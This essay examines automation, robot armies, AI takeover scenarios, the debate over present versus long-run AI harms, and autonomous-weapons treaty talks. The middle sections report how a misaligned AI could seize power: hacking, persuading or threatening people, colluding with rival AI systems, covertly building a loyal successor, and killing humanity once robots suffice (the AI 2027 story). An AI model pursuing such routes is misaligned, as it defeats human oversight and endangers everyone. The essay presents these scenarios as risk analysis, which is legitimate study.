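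Binder extends the argument from soldiers to taxpayers. Governments have always needed their citizens' money and military service, and Binder thinks this need has helped keep them accountable. Leontief, whose method Binder uses, expected machines to replace human workers much as engines replaced the horses that ploughed fields and carried cavalry.

Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The closest modern comparison Binder draws is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and many do.

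When large protests broke out in Bahrain in 2011, the monarchy could rely on security forces that included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries, and on troops from Saudi Arabia, so it had little need for its own citizens to put down the protests. Robots could give the same option to governments that have no rich neighbour and can't afford to hire foreigners.

Norway is a counterexample. It found a huge oilfield in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong courts, free elections and a free press. This suggests that automation would be most dangerous where such institutions are weak. But Norway also taxes its workers and conscripts its young people, so it has never been close to the situation Binder describes. Political scientists still disagree about how far oil causes dictatorship.

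Much would also depend on who owned the machines. If private companies owned them, the government would still need tax revenue, but a few owners would pay it and might then have enormous influence. If ownership were widespread, citizens would keep some of their economic power even without jobs.

Binder doesn't think a bad outcome is inevitable. The same machines could build houses and hospitals, and give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. People could be very comfortable under such a government, but they would have little economic leverage if it later decided to treat them badly.

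### What a two-year lead is worth

A country that automated first could also gain power over other countries. If production doubles every year, Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the production. More generally:

ratio of production = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 1.5 years | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 1.6 times |
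| 6 years | 1.3 times |

If two countries' robot stocks grow equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same but the gap widens. A country with four million robots has three million more than a rival with one million. After both stocks double three times, it has 32 million to the rival's eight million, a difference of 24 million.

A fourfold advantage in production can decide a war, and the United States made roughly four times as many aircraft as Japan during the Second World War. Automation would make population matter less, so a small country with a large automated industry could have more firepower than a much more populous country without one. But producing more doesn't guarantee victory, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

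An advantage in drone production matters even less against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suppose the weaker country could launch 500 warheads and the stronger one could stop 99% of them. Five would get through. If each killed 200,000 people, as in the estimate for San Francisco that Aguirre used, a million people would die. Making four times as many drones would not change that, unless the extra drones helped find the warheads before launch or shoot them down.

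A country with an industrial lead could build huge numbers of cheap sensors and interceptors, which might help it find submarines and mobile launchers and defend more cities. But it would have to find or intercept almost every missile, and its rival could respond by building more missiles or hiding them better. The rival might also attack while its weapons still worked. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of how AI might develop, some Chinese officials who fear falling behind urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. An industrial lead could therefore be most dangerous while it is still growing, before it is large enough to win a war.

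Most countries don't have nuclear weapons, so they would have much less protection against a neighbour with an automated army unless a nuclear power was willing to defend them.

### Would an AI system need robots?

A misaligned AI system would depend on people even more than a dictator does. In her Asterisk interview, Ajeya Cotra tests independence by asking whether, if a plague killed everyone, AI systems could keep their power stations running, repair whatever broke, and mine the materials they needed to expand. Today they could do none of this, and the data centres would soon lose power.

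*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, explains why needing robotic infrastructure would make an attack on humanity risky for an AI system. Computers need a constant supply of electricity, whereas people can survive without it. The most capable AI systems run in a limited number of data centres, which an army could bomb or disconnect. Building ordinary robots to replace human workers would take time, and people could see the factories and attack them.

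Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, thinks an AI system could be dangerous well before then. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities working together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they would do this and asks whether they could succeed.

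Developing an advanced AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever developed the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, which would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that the copies could do any job a person can do remotely, so they could earn money to rent more computers.

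Karnofsky compares AI systems to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. These people could still make money, break into computer systems, and persuade, pay or threaten people to act for them. They could also operate robots and weapons remotely. Karnofsky expects people to connect AI to many of these machines anyway, because it would be profitable.

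The number of copies is very uncertain. *AI 2027* has only 300,000 copies of its first AI system that surpasses every human researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to about 15 million people, less than a tenth of Karnofsky's figure. Even this workforce speeds up the company's research only about 50-fold, because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Breaking into a bank or persuading a general might also involve delays. Still, the equivalent of 15 million skilled workers is far more than any company employs now.

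Human helpers are a weaker point in the argument. People do work for employers, including criminals, whom they have never met. But helpers can change their minds or go to the police, and an AI system that relied on thousands of them would have the same problem as the plotters in Moscow. Its position would be stronger if most of them didn't know they were doing anything wrong.

In his essay, Karnofsky considers whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check, as rival countries often do. He thinks this would not help if they had more in common with each other than with people and were willing to cooperate. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave more weight to the difficulty of coordinating, saying that many of the obstacles to a takeover might come from the need for AI systems at different companies to work together.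 He also thought an AI system might not have to fight for control, because people would keep putting it in charge of more things.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An AI system might govern through people, as every dictator has, without needing robots, but it would need robots to survive without people. Until it had them, killing everyone would also destroy its own power supply, so a system that planned ahead would have a strong reason not to.

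### The robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* combines the two ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system turns out to be misaligned. A committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings.

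In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese company is only two months behind. The AI system designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people. The successor could attempt a coup in late 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence through useful advice and ordinary lobbying instead. The writers deliberately avoid giving it the power to hypnotise anyone, and say the story would still work if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

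Robots arrive in 2028. Each country's AI system warns its military about the other country's new weapons, and American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking people out of decisions. Both governments set up special zones for new factories. At first, human workers build the factories, following instructions the AI system sends to their phones and glasses. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month.

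The American and Chinese AI systems then make a secret deal. By 2029 everyone knows that the machines could overpower humanity, but nothing bad happens and trust keeps growing. In 2030 the AI system that now controls both countries' machines kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors. According to *AI 2027*'s short summary, the AI attacks only after there are enough robots.

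Robots therefore do little of the killing in this story and play almost no part in winning political power. They matter because they let the AI system do without human workers. The story largely matches Karnofsky's view of how an AI system could gain power and Cotra's view of what it would need before it could get rid of people.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain instead stops using the misaligned system and builds one that obeys a small group of officials and company leaders. The group uses its power fairly well, but nobody could have forced it to. This is close to the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and it arises because people succeeded in controlling the AI.

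A million robots a month is a bold forecast. It is about 22 times the rate in 2024, when factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Such numbers may be possible, since Epoch AI estimates that suppliers could support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply. The speed is harder to believe, because the scenario allows less than a year for its main expansion. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, with the government's full support, and didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. The scenario relies on converted factories and superintelligent managers to make up the difference, and the effect of such managers is untested.

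### How the dates have moved

The forecast in *AI 2027* was less definite than the title suggests. According to a footnote in it by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035 at publication. The story shows something close to the single most likely path, which can reach AGI before the median date because so many of the other possible paths reach it later.

Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. Some are for narrower milestones than AGI. An "automated coder" is good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

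| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |
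| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change in April and says that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. Some details were also wrong. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this did not seem to have happened.

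The biggest change came in November, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at under 4%.

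That is a reason both to take fast progress seriously and not to rely too heavily on the new dates. The forecasters changed the dates mainly because of one report, and they say they published quickly and may have made errors. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

All these revisions are about software. Even if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, we would still know little about how long it would take to build a steelworks or train a robot to repair a transformer. If factories took five years to catch up instead of one, there would be a long period when very capable AI systems still needed people. Kokotajlo expects the whole process to end badly by default. Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo puts the odds of the better future he hopes for at only about 25–30%.

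### The argument from physical constraints

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues that human extinction is very unlikely because AI needs people to keep it running. The researchers, three from Canadian universities and one from Google, wrote it mainly to argue that present harms should come first. They accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people, for instance if someone connected it to nuclear weapons, but they doubt the scenario in which a superintelligent system turns on humanity.

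Some people argue that a superintelligent AI system would presumably understand that it depends on humans for energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It would therefore try to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. It might decide that people were superfluous if machines had taken over mining, shipping, construction, chip-making and power generation. But they argue that this takeover would take a long time, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each major step. They also think robotics is advancing much more slowly than AI, because software can be copied almost instantly and machines can't.

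Industrial robots are still few compared with human workers, and most can do only a few tasks. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million at work in 2024, while the world had roughly 3.6 billion human workers, more than 700 for each robot.

The comparison with plants offers only limited reassurance, because people depend on plants and still cut down forests, keeping the plants they need where they want them. An AI system's dependence on human workers is a good argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against a loss of power. The system would have a reason to keep some workers alive, but no obvious reason to let them govern themselves.

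The argument also weakens as robots spread. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots about four years after machines can do every job. If each did the work of three people by running day and night, they would replace 60 million workers, or less than 2% of the world's total. By the eighth year, the model has hundreds of millions of robots. At the same rate, 500 million robots would replace 1.5 billion workers, or about 40%. An AI system wouldn't need to replace everyone, since a large share of human work is feeding, teaching and caring for other people.

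The number of robots is a poor guide to whether they could do without human workers, because a single essential job could still require people. Advanced chips may be the best example, since even a world with a billion robots could need human engineers to produce them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using parts from thousands of suppliers.

But chips last for years, so an AI system would not need to make new ones immediately, though it would need a constant supply of electricity. If robots could keep the power on for five years while doubling their numbers every year, there would be 32 times as many of them by the end, and they would have had five years to learn the remaining jobs. The protection that Richards and colleagues describe could therefore end some time before the economy was fully automated.

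Their other defence is that people would see the danger coming. They are probably right that nobody could hide an automated economy, but people might not stop it, because each step would look like a normal investment. A company that buys robots to maintain a power station is trying to save money, and a government that automates a weapons factory is trying to keep up with its rivals. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the robot factories, and investors put trillions of dollars into them.

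## Does attention to long-run risks come at the expense of present harms?

Reading about AI catastrophes doesn't seem to make people worry less about the harm AI is doing now. It is harder to tell whether warnings of catastrophe draw money, laws or news coverage away from present harms, but the evidence so far shows no large effect. Political scientists use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that such warnings reduce concern for present harms or action on them.

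Researchers can test whether attention to long-run risks comes at the expense of present harms, but evidence alone can't settle which problems should get additional money or researchers. That also depends on how people weigh small chances of enormous harm.

### Why present harms might come first

People who want to protect civilians from drones have detailed evidence of the harm. Investigators could name the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia, and doctors near the front record what injured their patients. A town that hangs nets over the road to its hospital can find out within months whether drones hit fewer ambulances. Nobody can test a plan for stopping a robot army in 2040 that way, so a bad plan might receive funding for years before anyone noticed.

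In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-run risks matter but object to how people argue for putting them first. They complain that many leading figures in AI treat AGI as inevitable, which shifts the debate to how to control it and away from whether anyone should build it.

Critics also distrust the calculations used to justify putting long-run risks first. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts for their opinions, not from repeated trials like those used to find the probability that a coin lands heads. Multiplying even a 1% chance by an almost endless number of future people gives a result that outweighs anything that affects only people alive today. The calculation also leaves out human rights, which many people think nobody should trade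 away for a benefit elsewhere.

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same argument would justify abandoning all other priorities to prevent almost any imaginable disaster.

These objections are strong against arguments that rely on trillions of future lives, but weaker against concern about most of the dangers from robots and drones. A war that killed a million people would be terrible even if you counted only people alive today.

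Richards and colleagues also point out that governments can pass only so many laws each year. They give the example of asteroids. A large one could wipe out humanity, but countries spend relatively little on preventing an impact because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. But the example also supports doing some work early. Astronomers have already found most of the nearby asteroids big enough to cause a global disaster, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. This work was cheap by government standards and did not obviously take resources away from clean energy.

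Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, puts present harms first largely because it considers AGI remote. It claims there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim looked much weaker by November 2026, when METR found signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. There may still be good reasons to deal with present harms first, but it is no longer safe to assume there is "plenty of time" to address long-run risks.

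### Who benefits from the warnings?

Loi and colleagues argue that attention to long-run risks is convenient for AI companies, because a company can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding blame for the harm its products do now. In their view, the company keeps making profits if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

The timing of some warnings has also made critics suspicious. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that they did so just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Lennard includes "AI war machines" among the harms that talk of an apocalypse encourages people to ignore. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls AI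 extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find this explanation unconvincing. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.) Industries facing regulation have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. Telling politicians that a product might kill everyone could lead them to pass new laws.

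Companies can also benefit from a focus on the present. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta also donates to Brookings, which says donors do not influence its findings. Companies can gain from either argument, so their motives are a poor guide to which is right.

### Why long-run risks might come first

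A bad drone attack today kills dozens of people, whereas a global catastrophe would kill at least a million. Extinction would be permanent, and a dictatorship whose robots never refused orders might be too. Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a hostile superintelligence. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and changed the rules, but that method doesn't work if humanity can't recover from the first mistake.

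Preparation can also take a long time. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. If they waited to discuss limits on huge robot armies until somebody had one, they would have to negotiate with its owner. Limits are also harder to agree on once armies depend on a weapon. Ukraine, for example, already relies so heavily on drones that it is unlikely to accept a rule that would ground many of them.

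Defences may not need such a long lead time. Ukrainian engineers had developed their one-click interceptor within about four years of Russia's full-scale invasion. But drones killed many people in the meantime, and a country facing millions of autonomous drones might not have four years.

Supporters of early work, including 80,000 Hours, also say that too few people are working on long-run risks. An additional researcher usually adds more to a problem when few others are working on it. Loi and colleagues think these risks already get too much money, and cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety research. For comparison, ten American philanthropies said in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

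Neither cause looks short of money on those figures. But much of the safety money goes to research on controlling AI software, and far less seems to go to work on the dangers of robot armies or drone swarms. The claim of neglect is therefore more convincing for those dangers than for AI risk in general.

### How the ranking can change

Suppose a donor has enough money for one ten-year project and wants to save as many lives as possible. A rough estimate is:

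expected lives saved = chance of the harm × deaths if it happens × share of those deaths the project prevents

The numbers in this table are invented. The first row is a project to protect civilians from drone attacks, and the others are projects to prevent a catastrophe involving robots or drones.

| Project | Chance of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Share prevented | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
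| Protect civilians now | 100% | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Prevent a catastrophe | 1% | 1 million | 1% | 100 |
| Same, but the catastrophe is more likely | 10% | 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| Same, but unlikely and far deadlier | 1% | 100 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Same, but also much harder to prevent | 1% | 100 million | 0.01% | 100 |

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and a project would prevent 1% of those deaths. The project would be expected to save more lives than work on present harms that saves 500 people only if the probability of the catastrophe is above 5%. Few people could say confidently whether that probability is 1% or 10%, since estimates of rare disasters change so much with how the question is asked.

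People argue most about the first two columns of numbers, but the share prevented matters just as much. Even when a disaster is both likely and terrible, trying to prevent it can be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to make it less likely. The value of funding depends on what the extra money achieves, which may be a lot if nobody has tried the obvious measures yet.

People working on present harms can learn from the results, an advantage the calculation leaves out. If the nets over the hospital road don't work, the town can spend the money on something else next year. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it would give no weight to a bloodless coup that ended elections for good. A donor who considered both points might reasonably fund some work on present harms and some on long-run risks.

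### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

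Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

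Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
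|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

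The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Ratings for immediate harm rose in six of the seven results, though only one of those increases was clearly different from zero. If the distraction hypothesis were right, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

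The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop is less than 5% of the scale's range, and it did not recur in June with a larger sample. Half the people in the May experiment were British, so the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently, but chance is a simpler explanation. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes the results more accurately than their paper's title does.

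The experiments measured what people thought soon after reading five headlines, and months of alarming news could have a different effect. People could also give high ratings to both kinds of harm, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between them. The immediate harms that worried participants most included bias, misinformation and job losses. The published results include nothing on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about drones that kill civilians.

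*Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that long-run risks distract individuals from present harms. But it says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

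### Laws, money and news coverage

Swoboda and colleagues examined whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions. They broke the hypothesis into claims that such talk brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They found little support for the idea that the talk itself causes any of these. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and probably for much of the worry about extinction too.

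They rely partly on a 2023 analysis that collected five kinds of evidence from the months after existential risk became a major news story that spring. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, considers each kind of evidence weak on its own.

| Evidence | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses | Three of the four sessions on risk at that year's UK summit concerned subjects related to existential risk |
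| Google searches | Interest in existential risk had no clear effect on most searches about present harms | Other events could have affected both |
| Twitter followers | Campaigners on present harms gained followers at least as fast as before | Having followers is not the same as changing policy |
| Grants | Groups working on present harms won large new grants | Foundations decide slowly, and the groups might otherwise have received more |
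| Environmental politics | Air pollution fell in richer countries while people worried about climate change | It might have fallen faster without that worry |

The grants are probably the best of this evidence, because many critics fear losing funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, nearly four times the annual rate of its 2021 grant. But grants to a few successful organisations don't show what happened to the whole field.

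Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" were half a standard deviation lower after the burst of interest in existential risk than in the months before it, while searches for most other topics rose. The analysis nonetheless estimated that interest in existential risk had, if anything, slightly increased these searches, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small decrease. Events on the battlefield or at the UN could also explain the fall.

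In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that described negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered harm to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 33% covered legal problems and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7% covered existential risks.

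Few headlines were about existential risk, so if it displaced other coverage, it did not displace much. But the count doesn't show what journalists would have written otherwise, and paywalls and missing pages kept nearly three-quarters of the selected articles out of the study. The model was also unreliable on some categories. The study counted wars that result from losing control of AI as existential risks, so its categories don't cleanly separate weapons risks from extinction risks.

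Laws have continued to cover both kinds of harm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The next year he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks and another to protect users of companion chatbots. California's legislature was evidently able to work on both kinds of harm in the same year, though one state is a small sample.

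Most of this evidence predates the warnings of autumn 2026. Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that November for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but feared that they would be unable to talk about anything else, including the effect of AI on jobs. He could be right about 2026 even if the same complaint was wrong in 2023.

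### Do people have to choose?

Tokson, Arbel and Lin, three law professors, argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that addressing present harms and addressing long-run risks help each other. Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. The same tests can reveal that a chatbot produces abusive text, that users can easily manipulate it, or that it gives out dangerous information. A law that requires testing for present harms would also give regulators a starting point for overseeing more capable systems when they arrive.

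Tokson and colleagues also expect fear of catastrophe to win over politicians who care little about privacy or discrimination. However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, find that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't connect the danger with their own lives. If so, warnings of extinction may help other campaigns less than Tokson and colleagues hope, but they may also be less of a threat to those campaigns.

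Reducing long-run risks sometimes conflicts with reducing present harms. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the public release of AI models might help prevent a dangerous system from escaping control, but could also make AI less transparent and help large companies become monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the distraction hypothesis but accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could make AI less discriminatory without helping to prevent extinction. Much of the public argument therefore presents a false choice, but some decisions about budgets and laws do involve choosing between the two aims.

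Present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a larger danger. This is plausible, but neither paper measures how large the effect is. The argument is a reason to take both problems seriously, but without an estimate it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide money between them.

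In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) suggest dividing the debate differently, according to whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the institutions and habits that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the first seriously. People who mainly want to protect existing jobs and professions from AI tend to take only the second seriously.

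Kapoor and colleagues want more people to work on both long-run risks and present harms. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also want a wide range of defences, and call society's resilience the most neglected. Against drones, such defences could include shelters, spare parts for power stations and cheap interceptors, which are useful whether a pilot or software is steering the attack. They were announcing a research organisation to work on such questions, so they had a reason to call the subject neglected. Even so, their approach suits drones well because it doesn't require agreement about when AGI will arrive.

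### Weapons that both sides oppose

Autonomous weapons are hard to place in the dispute over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophes. In 2023 Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch urged people to concentrate on known problems with AI, such as biased data and lost privacy, instead of speculative ones. But Human Rights Watch had helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ten years earlier, when weapons that chose their own human targets were still mostly speculative.

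The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, also campaigns against autonomous weapons. Even Richards and colleagues, who consider extinction by AI very unlikely, want people to sound the alarm if governments build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, which they think would be dangerous with or without superintelligence.

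A problem can get too little attention even when two groups oppose it. Loi and colleagues' examples of AlgorithmWatch's work include election misinformation, data centres, working conditions and discrimination, but not weapons. Researchers who worry about extinction often concentrate on controlling AI software. Each group could assume that work on weapons is mainly the other's job.

The two groups may also want different rules. Someone mainly concerned about civilian deaths might accept a weapon that reliably attacked only soldiers, while someone who fears a nuclear war might oppose it because leaders could be more willing to use it. The groups can campaign together against cheap drones that target people, but they may disagree about a machine that attacks tanks.

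Some people who fear superintelligence make the opposite complaint, that campaigns against autonomous weapons distract from that risk. They argue that a superintelligent system could kill people without drones, and could hire mercenaries if it needed armed force. Better computer security or tighter control of biological laboratories might do more to stop it. After more than 100 experts asked the UN for a ban in 2017, Bogosian urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, not to work on stopping autonomous weapons.

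The complaint that long-run risks take attention away from present harms has some force if the only goal is to prevent an AI takeover. But autonomous weapons could help people carry out a coup or start a nuclear war without any superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute also sees agreements on these weapons as practice for governing AGI, because both involve military secrecy and rival governments that fear falling behind. Some critics doubt that the lessons would carry over, and no government has yet been able to test this.

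The complaint also depends on the same assumption as the distraction hypothesis, that the total amount of attention is fixed, so more attention to one danger means less for others. Anyone who rejects that assumption when it is used to criticize warnings of extinction needs separate evidence before using it to criticize campaigns about weapons.

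## Can the same rules address present harms and long-run risks?

A few rules could reduce both present harms and long-run risks. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would protect civilians now and make mass killing by drone swarms harder later. Other measures help mainly with one or the other. Nets over roads can protect people from drone attacks now, but they can't stop a coup. Inspecting fully automated factories would address only long-run risks, because no such factories exist today.

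Governments have made little progress even on rules that would help with both present harms and long-run risks. On 21 November 2026, after 12 years of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

The leading proposal would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ban would cover weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons used to target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out restrictions for the rest in 2021. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. Each attack would be limited in area and duration,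 and a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

The Zaporizhzhia drone was probably looking for a propane tank, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it. The restrictions would have applied because a petrol station is not military by nature, civilians were nearby, and nobody could have switched off a drone that had no antenna. The test near Bakhmut, in which a manufacturer reportedly set ten drones to destroy everything they encountered, would have broken the ban. Ukraine's one-click interceptor would probably be legal.

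The proposal could still fail if its definitions are too narrow. In 2018 China suggested defining unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop them and that they kept learning by themselves. The Zaporizhzhia drone would not have met that definition, and almost no other existing weapon would.

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, asked governments to agree on binding rules by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, seven weeks after the Zaporizhzhia strike. *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans. In their statement, published by the ICRC, they called the November conference "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations.

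### How one country can stop a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. It is a framework with five protocols so far, each covering one kind of weapon or the explosives that wars leave behind. Members can add new protocols, which take effect six months after 20 states accept them and bind only the states that accept them.

Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This gives military powers a reason to take part, because nobody can outvote them. It also means a protocol is likely to require little of them.

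The system has sometimes worked, as in 1995, when members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made much use of them. A year later they could agree only to restrict anti-personnel landmines, so Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban outside the convention. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face a similar choice between a weak agreement that includes the main military powers and a stronger one without them.

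Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reports that the previous review conference, held about every five years, agreed only to keep talking about autonomous weapons. In 2023 members gave a group of government experts a more definite job. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The convention's other business sometimes received little time. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that monitors the talks, reports that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes.

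### Five days in November

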